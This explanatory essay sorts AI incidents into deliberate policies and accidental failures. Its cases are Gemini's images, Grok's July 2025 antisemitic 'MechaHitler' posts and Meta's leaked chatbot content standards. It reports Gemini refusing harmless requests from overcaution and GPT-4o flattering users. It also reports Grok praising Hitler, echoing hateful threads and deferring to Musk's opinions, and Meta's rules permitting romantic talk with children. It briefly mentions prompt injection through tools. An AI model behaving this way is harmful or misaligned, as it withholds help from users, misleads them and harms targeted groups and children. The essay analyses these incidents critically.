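# Deliberate policy and accidental failure as causes of AI incidents

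## What is the difference between a deliberate policy and an accidental failure?

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system harms someone or comes close to it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares the main definitions. The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit's public catalogue, includes near misses. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, counts only actual harm that results from a system's "development, use or malfunction". Neither definition depends on whether the developer chose the behaviour that caused the harm.

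A policy incident follows from a rule, instruction or product setting that the developer chose, whether or not the developer wanted the harm. The usual examples are xAI's instruction to its chatbot Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims, which preceded Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025, and Meta's written rules on what its chatbots could say. An accidental failure comes from a fault in training, testing or software that produced behaviour the developer did not choose. The usual example is the April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users.

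People care about the difference because they treat incidents as evidence about the developer. A rule the developer chose seems to show what it values, while a bug seems to show only that it made a mistake. Whether either inference holds depends on what "chosen" means, which is hard to define. A developer shapes a chatbot at half a dozen points, and at each one it can make a deliberate choice without choosing the behavior that results.

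### Where a chatbot's behaviour is set

A chatbot begins as a base model, a network that has learned from large amounts of text to continue a passage. A base model has no settled manner towards users, so developers give it one in post-training. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI first trains the model on a broad set of ideal answers written by people or other models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, OpenAI rates them with several reward signals, and it adjusts the model to make highly rated answers more likely. A reward signal is a score for some quality, such as whether the answer is correct or safe, or whether users like it. OpenAI also has to decide how much weight to give each signal.

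A developer chooses a training signal, but the signal may end up rewarding something the developer did not choose. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives two examples. Users may rate answers that agree with them above answers that are correct, and a developer that rewards a model for refusing malicious requests can end up with a model that refuses far too much. In both cases the developer had a decent reason for using the signal. Training data that is false, unrepresentative or poisoned by an outsider also introduces plain faults.

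In a harmless case from 2026, a deliberate choice had an accidental result. OpenAI offered a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT that was meant to be playful, with an instruction to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". ChatGPT then began to mention goblins and gremlins unusually often, which nobody had intended. According to Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us*, OpenAI traced this to one reward signal, which scored answers that mentioned such creatures above otherwise similar answers that didn't. The habit spread to answers outside the Nerdy setting. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, the company retired the personality in March, removed the signal and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool to curb the mentions of goblins.

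Content standards are a developer's internal rules on which answers are acceptable. OpenAI also publishes a set of rules, the Model Spec, and judges answers against it. A policy is deliberate when someone writes into such rules that a certain kind of answer is acceptable. Accidental failures happen when the rules don't cover a common case, or when training doesn't teach the model to follow them.

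Changing the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the chatbot receives before the user's message, is faster because it requires no retraining. In September 2024, as Ezell and colleagues recount, Anthropic added a line telling Claude 3.5 Sonnet not to call events after its training cutoff unverified or rumours, but simply to mention the cutoff. This is about as clear a case of deliberate policy as one finds, because the line describes almost exactly the behaviour Anthropic wanted. Looser wording is more likely to have unintended effects, since a line written for one topic can affect answers on another. The software around the model can also fail, for example when a scanner misses malicious instructions hidden in a tool.

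Tests before release determine which behaviour reaches users, though they do not shape it directly. OpenAI lists automated evaluations of skills such as maths and coding, hands-on sessions with experienced staff, safety evaluations, and A/B tests, in which a small number of users get the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. The company chooses what to test and which bad results can block a launch. In the spring of 2025, the safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, while those for hallucination (confident falsehood) and deception served more to track progress. A model could therefore do badly on hallucination or deception and still be released without anyone breaking a rule.

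Launching an AI system is always a choice, even when the system contains a fault that nobody intended. An accidental failure can therefore reach the public through a deliberate decision.

### Intending an instruction and intending its result

Google's trouble with its Gemini chatbot in February 2024 shows the difference between a deliberate policy and an accidental failure. Google had added an image generator to Gemini, and three weeks later it turned off the generation of pictures of people because some were historically inaccurate or offensive. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), a Google senior vice president, explained that the company had tuned the feature to avoid known problems with image generators and wanted it to work for users all over the world. Someone who asks for football players, or for a person walking a dog, may well want to see a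 range of people. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", such as a request for people in a particular historical setting.

Google meant to instruct the system to vary the people it drew, but did not mean to produce false history. (Raghavan speaks of "tuning", which leaves open whether the instruction was in the training or in text added to the user's request.) This was still a policy incident, because the pictures followed from a setting Google had chosen. Raghavan's second cause was that the model had over time grown "way more cautious than we intended" and was refusing some harmless requests altogether. By his account nobody chose this, so the incident was partly a policy incident and partly an accidental failure. Google apologised for both at once. This is the company's own account, though a firm trying to look blameless would probably not have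 volunteered that it chose the setting behind the worst pictures.

We can therefore know that a developer chose an instruction without knowing what the developer thought it would do. Law and everyday morality have long sorted harms by what the person responsible knew and wanted, and four grades are enough to classify them. An invented lender with a customer-service chatbot can illustrate all four. Borrowers who fall behind have a right to a repayment plan, and in each version of the example some of them don't get one and lose their homes.

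1. Harm intended. The lender instructs the chatbot to tell borrowers in arrears that no such plan exists, because it makes more money by taking their homes.
2. Harm foreseen and accepted, which is recklessness. The lender instructs the chatbot to keep answers under forty words, to save money. A tester reports that the short answers leave out the plan and that people will lose their homes over it. A manager reads the report and launches anyway.
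3. Harm that the lender should have foreseen, which is negligence. The instruction is the same, but no tester ever asks about arrears, although a third of the messages the lender receives are about nothing else.
4. Harm nobody could reasonably foresee. The testers ask about arrears hundreds of times, and the chatbot always offers the plan, using its initials to stay within forty words. Months later a swindle with the same initials is all over the news, and borrowers take the offer for a scam.

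All four lenders chose an instruction, so all four cases are policy incidents, yet the blame ranges from very heavy to almost none. Blame for accidental failures covers the same range, except for the very heaviest. If a botched training run, rather than a word limit, had made the chatbot omit the plan, a manager who launched it despite the tester's report would be just as reckless. Much confusion comes from treating whether the developer chose the behaviour as the answer to what it knew about the harm.

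Negligence seems the most likely grade of fault for Gemini. People often ask image generators for historical scenes, and it is easy to foresee that a push towards variety will go wrong there. But Raghavan does not discuss whether anyone at Google raised the problem before the launch. If someone did, the fault would be more serious than negligence.

### How researchers sort incidents by intent

The most careful attempt to sort real incidents along these lines comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, drew six "harm mechanisms" from more than 200 cases in the AI Incident Database. Three count as intentional:

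- harm by design, from systems that someone built for harmful purposes
- misuse, where a user turns a system to harm against the developer's intentions
- attacks on the AI system itself

The other three count as unintentional:

- AI failures, meaning errors, malfunctions and bias
- failures of human oversight, where the person who should have caught the problem did not
- integration harm, where a system works as meant but does damage because of the setting it was put in

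The first 200 or so cases were not a random sample, and the database had grown by more than half since Hoffmann's team began working on them in 2023. Hoffmann therefore checked the scheme on 200 randomly chosen cases. AI failures contributed to 89 of these. In 48 cases, she could not tell whether the harm was by design or the result of misuse, because outsiders rarely know which model was involved or what its maker built it for.

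Hoffmann acknowledges that intent is "a spectrum" and that many incidents fall in the middle, where developers neglected to think about consequences or recklessly disregarded harm that was easy to foresee. To classify these with certainty, she would need to know how the company made its decisions, which companies seldom disclose. She therefore assumes the harm was unintentional unless there is evidence to the contrary. This is reasonable for a researcher relying on press reports, but it means readers cannot tell from her split between intentional and unintentional harm how often developers were reckless.

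This scheme classifies policy incidents poorly. The developer designed the behaviour, but the harm by design label requires an intention to cause harm, and its central examples are weapons and apps that make fake nude pictures of real people. A company that loosens a chatbot's rules to make it more fun or less preachy usually does not intend harm. Its incident is classed as integration harm or, if the output looks like an error, as an AI failure, alongside real malfunctions. Gemini's pictures would probably be classed as an AI failure. The 89 is therefore not an estimate of how many incidents were accidental failures in the sense of behaviour nobody chose.

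Harm by design and integration harm can be hard to separate, as Hoffmann acknowledges and her own examples show. Her examples of harm by design include online marketplaces that allegedly rigged their search rankings to favour their own products. Her examples of integration harm include Starbucks, whose scheduling software fitted shifts to predicted customer numbers and left workers with erratic hours and pay. If the allegations against the marketplaces are true, they and Starbucks both sought profit and let others bear the harm. The marketplaces' gain came directly from their rivals' sales, which may justify the different classification, but the distinction is slight.

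*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), which describes a database led by researchers at MIT, calls a risk intentional if it is "an expected outcome from pursuing a goal" and unintentional if the outcome is unexpected. Expecting an outcome is a much weaker condition than wanting it. The manager in the second lender example did not want anyone to lose a home, but he had read the report and expected that some people would, so his case counts as intentional under the MIT wording. Hoffmann's default would make it unintentional. The two schemes therefore differ on recklessness, which is also the grade that matters most for judging a developer.

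Of the risks in the 2024 MIT paper's database, 34% were intentional, 35% unintentional and 31% unclear or mixed. The risks were drawn from 65 earlier documents, so the percentages measure what experts write about, which may be quite different from what happens. Only 2% were risks that a human causes intentionally before a system's release, the category where one would look for a developer's deliberate design choices. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) reports that the collection has since grown to 1,725 risks from 74 sources. Sidhu and colleagues note that a separate tracker now applies the same categories to actual incidents, although the categories were not designed for that purpose.

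A third approach is to classify incidents without considering intent. *Whose Risks Count* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, classifies them only by whether the harm arose from the use a system was evidently for or from misuse. It counts harm from a system's "errors, bias or design" as within the system's purpose. Coders can make this distinction without guessing at anyone's state of mind, but a policy incident and an accidental failure get the same label.

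Applied to the invented lender, the three schemes come out roughly like this:

| The lender's case | Hoffmann | Slattery and colleagues | *Whose Risks Count* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm intended | Intentional (harm by design) | Intentional | Within purpose |
| Recklessness | Unintentional by default | Intentional | Within purpose |
| Negligence | Unintentional | Unintentional | Within purpose |
| Unforeseeable harm | Unintentional | Unintentional | Within purpose |

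Sidhu and colleagues argue that several taxonomies can usefully coexist because they answer different questions. But none of the three separates negligence from bad luck, and all of them depend on facts that may be missing. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues explain in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that editors work from news stories and court filings, while the developer holds most of the technical detail, and sometimes some of it is unknown even to the developer. In one of the taxonomies the database hosts, coders mark each technical cause as "known" or "potential", and the same distinction seems useful when discussing intent.

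### The objection to "accident"

Some people would rather drop the word "accident" altogether. *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (Krueger, 2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues against it in discussions of existential risk, the danger that AI wipes out humanity or does something comparably terrible. The argument also applies to smaller harms. Krueger says "accident" makes the harm sound unpredictable when it was an obvious risk that people did not take seriously enough. The word also excuses developers who should have known better, some of whom "almost certainly did". He objects to "misuse" as well, because it suggests that someone intended the harm. Krueger expects the motives to be more ordinary, since most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk to everyone else in return for a large benefit to themselves.

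Several readers did not understand the word "accident" the way he did. Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. Steven Byrnes cited the presidential commission on the accident at Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant, which had "accident" in its title and assigned plenty of blame. Olivier Coutu, however, noted that road-safety specialists are abandoning the term because it suggests that no one is at fault. Evidently some people think the word excuses those involved and others don't, and argument won't settle that disagreement.

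Krueger later clarified that he minded the two words less than their use as a dichotomy, and he is right. If every harm must be either an accident or a misuse, there is no category for recklessness and negligence, which probably account for a large share of what goes wrong at companies in a hurry. As he wrote in the comments, "A known side-effect is not an accident." Separating cause from grade answers most of this objection, because a fault that the developer knew about and shipped is then accidental in its cause and reckless in its grade. But readers will still take "accidental" to mean "blameless", however carefully anyone defines it. The grades also apply to one developer at a time, so they miss the competitive pressure that may push every developer to cut the same testing.

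The distinction is still useful because the two causes need different remedies. A commenter under Krueger's post argued by analogy with guns that better safety protocols help when someone takes a real gun for a prop, while school shootings call for better laws and security. Hoffmann makes the same point about AI. Testing protocols can reduce AI failures, but they will not repair weak human oversight, and security measures do not address integration harm. An accidental failure calls for better tests and cleaner training data. More testing would not have helped the borrowers whose lender wanted them misled, because a policy incident requires someone to change the rule, and perhaps also who gets to approve it.

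## How did Grok come to praise Hitler in July 2025?

xAI, a company that Elon Musk founded in 2023, makes the chatbot Grok. Musk also owns the social network X, formerly Twitter, where anyone can tag @grok in a post and get a public reply. On 8 July 2025 some of those replies praised Adolf Hitler, and that afternoon xAI switched them off. Many people blamed an instruction from two days earlier, in which xAI had told Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. xAI blamed a different and older set of instructions, which it said a software update had brought back by mistake.

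### From Musk's complaints to xAI's apology

Musk wanted a chatbot free of what he calls "woke" bias, but Grok's answers kept disappointing him. In June 2025 it told a user that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. This was correct, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised a version that would "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge". On 21 June he asked X users for training material that was "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true". Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, found that users offered claims that COVID-19 vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths and that Michelle Obama is a man.

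On Friday 4 July Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". Grok's faulty replies over the weekend included blaming cuts by Musk and President Trump for deaths in that weekend's Texas floods, and telling users that Jewish executives dominate the Hollywood studios and that critics connect this with "subversive" themes in films. At 7:01 pm Eastern time on Sunday 6 July, xAI added several lines to Grok's system prompt, which it publishes on the code-sharing site GitHub. As The Verge reported in *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'*, xAI instructed Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated.

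At about 11 pm Pacific time on Monday 7 July, xAI updated some code behind Grok's X account. It was Tuesday morning in Poland, where users were soon getting obscene replies about their politicians. Grok had answered similar questions neutrally the day before, according to *MechaHitler*, a video reconstruction by the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours.

The thread that made the news began around 8 am Pacific. A troll using the invented name Cindy Steinberg had celebrated the deaths of white children in the floods. When users tagged Grok, it remarked on the surname with "every damn time", a meme that antisemites use about Jewish names. Someone asked which 20th-century figure could best deal with the problem, and Grok answered, "Adolf Hitler, no question." Other users then competed to provoke worse replies, and Grok denied the Holocaust, wrote violent sexual fantasies about a real person, and began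 calling itself MechaHitler, after a character in an old video game.

xAI turned off the text replies at 3:13 pm Pacific, and it removed the "politically incorrect" line the same day. On 9 July Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". The full apology, for "horrific behavior", came in the night of 11 to 12 July, as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) recounts.

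### The published line and the revived instructions

In its statement, xAI traced the posts to "an update to a code path upstream of the @grok bot", which seems to mean software that helps assemble what the model reads. The update added retired instructions to Grok's prompt and stayed live for 16 hours. xAI called the cause "independent of the underlying language model" and said that no other service running on a Grok model had the problem. Its staff noticed bad replies on the morning of 8 July and ran ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system at a time to see which part matters. They concluded that three lines had caused the replies. These instructed Grok to be "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and reply "just like a human" while keeping things engaging.

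Only the line about giving offence is political. The other two are about manners, and a railway company might give them to a bot that answers questions about trains. They were dangerous on X because a reply that matches the tone of a vile thread will also be vile, and it adds another vile post for the next reply to match. xAI gave a similar explanation, saying that the lines made Grok put fitting in with earlier posts ahead of refusing "unsavory requests" and reinforced whatever leanings users had already triggered, "including any hate speech".

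The Verge pointed out in *xAI explains the Grok Nazi meltdown* that these are not the lines xAI added on 6 July. The two texts compare as follows.

| | Published lines | Revived instructions |
|---|---|---|
| In force | From about 4 pm Pacific on 6 July until some time on 8 July | From about 11 pm Pacific on 7 July until 3:13 pm on 8 July |
| When the public saw them | At once, on GitHub | In the apology |
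| Politics | Don't avoid "politically incorrect" claims | Be "maximally based" (slang for defiantly frank); don't fear to offend |
| The press | Assume its subjective viewpoints are biased | Don't "blindly defer" to it |
| Evidence | Claims must be well substantiated | Admit when guessing; give no links or citations |
| Manner | Nothing new | Match the tone of the post; be human and engaging |

Reports often confuse the outdated prompt with xAI's policy that week. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, for instance, places the permission for politically incorrect statements in the outdated prompt. This makes xAI look worse than its own account does, because it presents a retired text as current policy.

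But the revived text was similar to xAI's official policy. In May the official prompt told Grok "You are extremely skeptical", as The Verge reported in *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*, and warned it against deferring to mainstream authority or media. The revived text repeats both points. The same month, Grok wrote that it was "skeptical" of the figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust. xAI blamed an unauthorised change for Grok's trouble in May, according to NPR, but the scepticism may well have come from a sentence the company had approved.

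### Which text explains the posts?

The timing supports xAI's account. The published line had been in force for about 31 hours when the code update went live. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes users complaining that Grok now called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation. Those answers were partisan, but far less extreme than the MechaHitler posts. The reported praise of Hitler all falls within the 16 hours that the update was live. The Grok that people used privately, outside the X account, seems to have behaved normally throughout, as Mowshowitz noted at the time in *No, Grok, No*.

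Much of what Grok posted that day also served nobody's agenda. It wrote obscenely about the chief executive of X and targeted the president of Turkey, a country that blocked some of its content. A company tuning a chatbot for propaganda is unlikely to have chosen those targets.

The published line did, however, change Grok's answers to political questions. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that the newspaper later put 41 such questions to Grok under xAI's successive prompts. Asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to answer under the May prompt. Under the 6 July prompt it named the left, the reverse of the answer that had annoyed Musk. By 11 July its answers had moved right on more than half the questions, while a business version that runs without these prompts stayed fairly neutral. xAI chose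 that slant, and no software fault is needed to explain it.

Some of the evidence fits neither text. Grok posted the remarks about Jewish executives before xAI added the published line, and well before the code update. The Algemeiner's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Promoted Antisemitic Conspiracy Trope After New Upgrade* connects them with the upgrade Musk had announced on the Friday. xAI did not describe the contents of that upgrade in its apology. In June, according to eWeek, Grok had called claims of "Jewish control" antisemitic. A chatbot's answers vary with the wording of the question, so two replies don't prove much, but something other than the two known texts may have changed.

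Another objection is that Grok raised antisemitic themes by itself. The historian Angus Johnston called the explanations from xAI and Musk "easily falsified", in a post that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reproduces. He cited a widely shared thread in which Grok was the first to write anything bigoted and several users objected without effect. The Steinberg thread is similar in one respect, since the troll's post was hateful about white children and Grok was the one that brought up Jews.

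xAI's account has only a partial answer. Echoing cannot explain a theme that nobody had raised. The line about giving offence might, together with the one about being engaging, because xAI said the instructions could produce "unethical or controversial opinions to engage the user" and did not say that a user had to voice the opinion first. But an instruction to offend doesn't specify whom. That Grok turned to Jewish surnames has to come from what the model had learned, or from posts it was reading on X, and xAI's statement sets the model aside. Musk did not. On 13 July, in a post that Maginative quotes, he complained that the internet holds a "vast mountain" of left-wing rubbish, a much smaller right-wing one, and little in between. By then, according to 80,000 Hours, he had also given up on curing Grok with a better system prompt, after several hours of trying.

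Experts disagreed about how much a prompt can do. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism nonprofit, told Czopek that a single sentence can fundamentally change a chatbot's replies. In Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, Solomon Messing, a New York University researcher who used to work at Twitter, thought a change in training was more likely. He agreed with Musk that users had baited Grok but thought this explained only some of the posts. Mowshowitz was sure that the published line alone would not have done this to a rival chatbot. He and Messing made these judgments before xAI disclosed the revived instructions, which are cruder than the published line and much more likely to produce such posts, so their doubts weaken xAI's final account less than the popular one.

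The X account may already have been running a new model, which would be more awkward for xAI. Read's *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?* reports a suggestion by Wyatt Walls, who tests language models, that xAI had quietly put Grok 4 on X before its official launch. Walls's evidence was that Grok had answered a question about Jeffrey Epstein in the first person, as if it were Musk. If he was right, the private Grok's normal behaviour is weaker evidence about the cause, because the two may have been different models. Both texts also seem to have been in the prompt together for part of 8 July. xAI did not say whether its ablations had included the published line, and it gave no figures from them.

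xAI's account is probably true but incomplete. Nobody has produced a better explanation for why Grok went from partisan to Nazi overnight, but a mistake in the code explains only when the instructions took effect. Somebody at xAI had deliberately written that Grok should not be afraid to offend people. The Hitler posts resulted from an accidental failure that put this old policy back into force.

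xAI seems to have been at least negligent. In 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter, and users got it to praise Hitler in less than a day. Anyone building a bot for the same site, and telling it to match the tone of whoever is talking, should have thought of Tay. xAI said that before it releases changes to the bot on X, it tests the prompt against the range of personas on the site. Either nobody ran those tests on the July update or the tests didn't reveal the problem.

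### The prompt changes of February and May

xAI had already explained two other embarrassments that year by changes to Grok's prompt. In February users found that xAI's new Grok 3 had an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". VentureBeat reported mounting criticism on X from tech workers and heavy users of AI. Igor Babuschkin, a senior xAI engineer, said that an employee who had come from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" had made the change, thinking it would help. According to Babuschkin, Musk was not involved, and xAI reversed the change once users pointed it out.

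On 14 May, Grok began replying to questions about baseball and television by bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a false claim that Musk has promoted. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* quotes xAI's statement that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m., bypassing its code review. xAI did not name the person. Many people suspected Musk because of the hour, though no evidence has emerged that it was him. xAI promised to publish its prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

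In February and May, somebody wrote an instruction that described the result fairly exactly, and Grok carried it out, if clumsily. xAI's defence was that the person had no authority to write it. In July, by contrast, xAI's account was that nobody had asked for anything like the result. The earlier incidents therefore raise the question of who counts as the developer. If an employee can change what millions of people read without anyone else agreeing, it is a bit generous to say that the company did not choose the change. The February edit also came two days after xAI had patched Grok to stop it saying that Musk and Trump deserved the death penalty, so the employee may have thought such edits were normal at the company.

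A sceptic will point out that all three faults leaned Musk's way. One protected his reputation, another spread his view of South Africa, and the July instructions mocked political correctness. Independent accidents should not line up like that. But these accidents were not independent, because xAI's staff spent those months pushing Grok in one direction, often through hasty edits to the prompt, and the slips of people who are all pushing one way will tend to land on that side. The alignment is good evidence of a policy, and rather weak evidence that anyone intended the particular disasters. (It did not last, either. In August 2026 Grok falsely accused Musk himself, and its account put this down to a "prompt-injection glitch", as IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026) reported.)

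The monitoring team that xAI promised in May did not catch the July update quickly. The old instructions stayed active overnight, California time, and xAI noticed the results only in the morning.

### Grok 4 and Musk's opinions

xAI launched its next model, Grok 4, on 9 July, the day after the Hitler posts. Its prompt again permitted politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. For the X account, xAI dropped the permission for about a week and brought it back on 15 July. One version of the restored wording asked for "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims", so the company had tightened the condition and kept the policy. If xAI thought the line harmless, this was consistent of it, and The Decoder's chronology has no second outbreak of Hitler worship after the line came back. That is some further evidence that the published line was not the main cause, though xAI had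 by then reworked the rest of the system as well.

Within about a day of the launch, users noticed that Grok 4 often looked up Musk's posts before answering a contentious question. The programmer Simon Willison asked it to say in one word whether it supported Israel or Palestine. It searched X for what Musk had written and cited his stance in its reasoning, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). A question about the best type of mango prompted no such search. When a user asked whom "one" should support, instead of whom Grok supported, Grok gave a longer answer with a range of sources.

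Nobody could find an instruction to consult Musk. Willison guessed that the model had learned that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI, and so used his opinions to form its own. xAI gave a similar explanation on 15 July, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces. When a user asked what it thought, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions and searched for what xAI or Musk had said, in order "to align itself with the company". The statement also said that Grok 4 has no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web, found the previous week's jokes, and answered "MechaHitler". xAI added a line to the prompt requiring answers to come from Grok's "independent analysis", and said that a fix to the model itself would follow.

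Of everything Grok did that summer, deferring to Musk looks most like something he ordered, but nobody has found an order for it. Training may have taught Grok to defer, deliberately or by accident, but outsiders cannot inspect xAI's training. The American Prospect (2025) reported that experts thought Musk was almost certainly having Grok fine-tuned, or its prompt changed, to make it more right-wing. But a company that wanted a chatbot to share Musk's views would presumably not have wanted it to show users that it was searching for them.

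### A fault, a design or a blunder

xAI's own reading is that a software fault made Grok depart from its "intended behavior", which is to give truthful and helpful replies. This is easy to believe about the praise of Hitler. It is much less convincing about the general slant, which xAI pursued in public and resumed within days. On 10 July, with the X account still silent, Grok's output on threats to Western civilisation displeased Musk, and he promised a user that he would fix it in the morning.

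Beacken and Becker (2025), who study antisemitism online, call the behaviour "engineered, not emergent" in *Chatbot Grok Doesn't Glitch—It Reflects X*, an essay for Tech Policy Press. They argue that xAI trained a bot on a platform full of hate speech, designed it to fit in there, and told it to distrust journalists, so that antisemitism was the predictable result of "deliberate design choices". They don't claim that anyone ordered praise of Hitler. They published the essay more than two weeks after the apology, yet they quote only the published lines, leave out the condition about substantiation, and never mention the revived instructions. The revived instructions support their argument better, because they included a rule to match the tone of the post, which is close to a literal instruction to fit in.

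Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, asked whether malice or stupidity had caused Grok's partisan answers over the weekend, which leaned heavily on single sources. He thought it was impossible to tell from the answers alone whether someone had steered Grok towards those sources or xAI had let it rely on whatever it found. He was more certain that Musk had not intended the Hitler posts. He thought Musk's actual intentions were probably "rather vile", but that Musk would have stopped the posts had he known about them. Mowshowitz agreed with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had pointed out that the posts alienated powerful people and that X silenced Grok at once. But xAI had already had two scandals, and Mowshowitz saw a clear pattern of "deeply irresponsible" failures and advised people to trust the company less.

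Stupidity seems the better explanation for 8 July, and it is compatible with much of what Beacken and Becker argue, since people can choose a design deliberately and still be foolish about its consequences. How foolish xAI was depends on why it had retired the old instructions, which its apology didn't explain. If staff were just tidying up, the company was careless with its code. If they had dropped the instructions because they had already seen Grok become nasty when following them, xAI knew what the text could do and left it where an update could reactivate it.

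## What did Meta's chatbot rules allow, and who approved them?

xAI blamed Grok's worst posts on instructions it had already retired. The rules that embarrassed Meta a month later were still in force when a reporter asked about them. Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and all three apps offer its chatbots: an assistant called Meta AI, and a large number of characters, or personas, with their own profile photos and back stories. Users build many of the characters themselves. In August 2025 the news agency Reuters described an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which set out what these chatbots could say. Meta confirmed that it was genuine. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it, including the chief ethicist, as Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report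 shows* recounts.

### How written standards shape a chatbot

Meta's staff and contractors use the rulebook to decide which behaviour to treat as acceptable when they build and train a chatbot. At most companies, a contractor typically reads a user's message and one or more answers from the model, finds the rule that covers the case, and marks each answer acceptable or unacceptable. The developer then trains the model to give answers like the acceptable ones. Before a release, testers use the same rules to decide which answers to report as faults.

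A permission in such a document therefore affects a chatbot's behavior indirectly. If a rule allows romantic talk with a child, a contractor who sees a flirtatious answer has no reason to mark it down, and a tester has no reason to report it. A model that has learned from a great deal of romantic fiction will keep whatever tendency to flirt it already had, even though the rule doesn't require flirting.

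The standards included a caveat that acceptable answers were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". On a charitable reading, they set a minimum, and Meta hoped its chatbots would do better. That is a partial defence, but a company that wants better answers has to train for them, and the contractors who mark the answers work from the minimum. Willison (2025) found the contents "grim", but called documents like this some of the best documentation of how a chatbot can be expected to behave and wished that AI companies published more of them.

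### What the standards permitted and forbade

The standards sorted sample answers into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Those that Reuters described include the following.

| Subject | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Children | Romantic or sensual conversation; remarks on a child's attractiveness | Describing sexual acts to a child in role-play; calling a child under 13 sexually desirable |
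| Race and other protected traits | Statements that demean people | Other hate speech |
| False information | Invented claims about real people, if the chatbot says they are untrue | The same claims without the disclaimer |
| Violent pictures | A boy punching a girl; an old man being kicked | Death or gore; one small girl impaling another |
| Sexualised pictures of celebrities | A harmless picture instead | Nudity |

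The passage on children caused most of the outrage. It allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", and one sample reply marked acceptable admired the body of an eight-year-old. *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* quotes the limit that followed, which made it unacceptable to describe sexual actions to a child when role-playing. Whoever drafted this was trying to separate romance from sex and permit only romance. That distinction is sensible in rules for adults, but a chatbot should not have romantic conversations with an eight-year-old at all.

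The standards banned hate speech, with an exception for statements that demean people because of a protected characteristic. Under this exception, Meta AI could write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. It could also write an article claiming that a living member of the British royal family had a sexually transmitted infection, as long as it added that the claim was false. However, Meta AI could not give definitive legal, medical or financial recommendations, or encourage users to break the law.

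Evelyn Douek, who studies the regulation of online speech at Stanford Law School, told Reuters she was puzzled that Meta would allow some of this material. She distinguished between a platform letting a user post vile content and the platform producing it. The Decoder (2025) connected the rules with Meta's hiring of a right-wing activist to deal with complaints about "woke AI". The hiring would not explain the passage on children. It might help explain the exception for demeaning statements, although nobody has shown a causal link.

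### Was the passage on children a mistake?

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that the examples "were and are erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", and that Meta had removed them. He said such conversations should never have been allowed. Meta's policies prohibit content that sexualises children and sexualised role-play between adults and minors, though he conceded the company had enforced them inconsistently. A Meta representative also said the passages were hypotheticals and not actual policy, according to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots*.

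The point about hypotheticals is weak because every example in a document like this is hypothetical, and contractors rely on the examples because a general rule seldom settles a particular case. Contractors will accept an answer that is marked as acceptable in an example.

"Erroneous" is harder to judge, because it can mean that nobody intended to write the rule or that somebody intended it and was wrong. Meta's defence works only with the first meaning. That reading is somewhat plausible, since few executives read every line of a 200-page document before approving it, and in a company of Meta's size one team's rules may well contradict another's. But the chief ethicist and the lawyers were presumably there to catch this kind of passage. The passage also seems deliberate, because it includes a permission, examples of what is permitted, and a limit.

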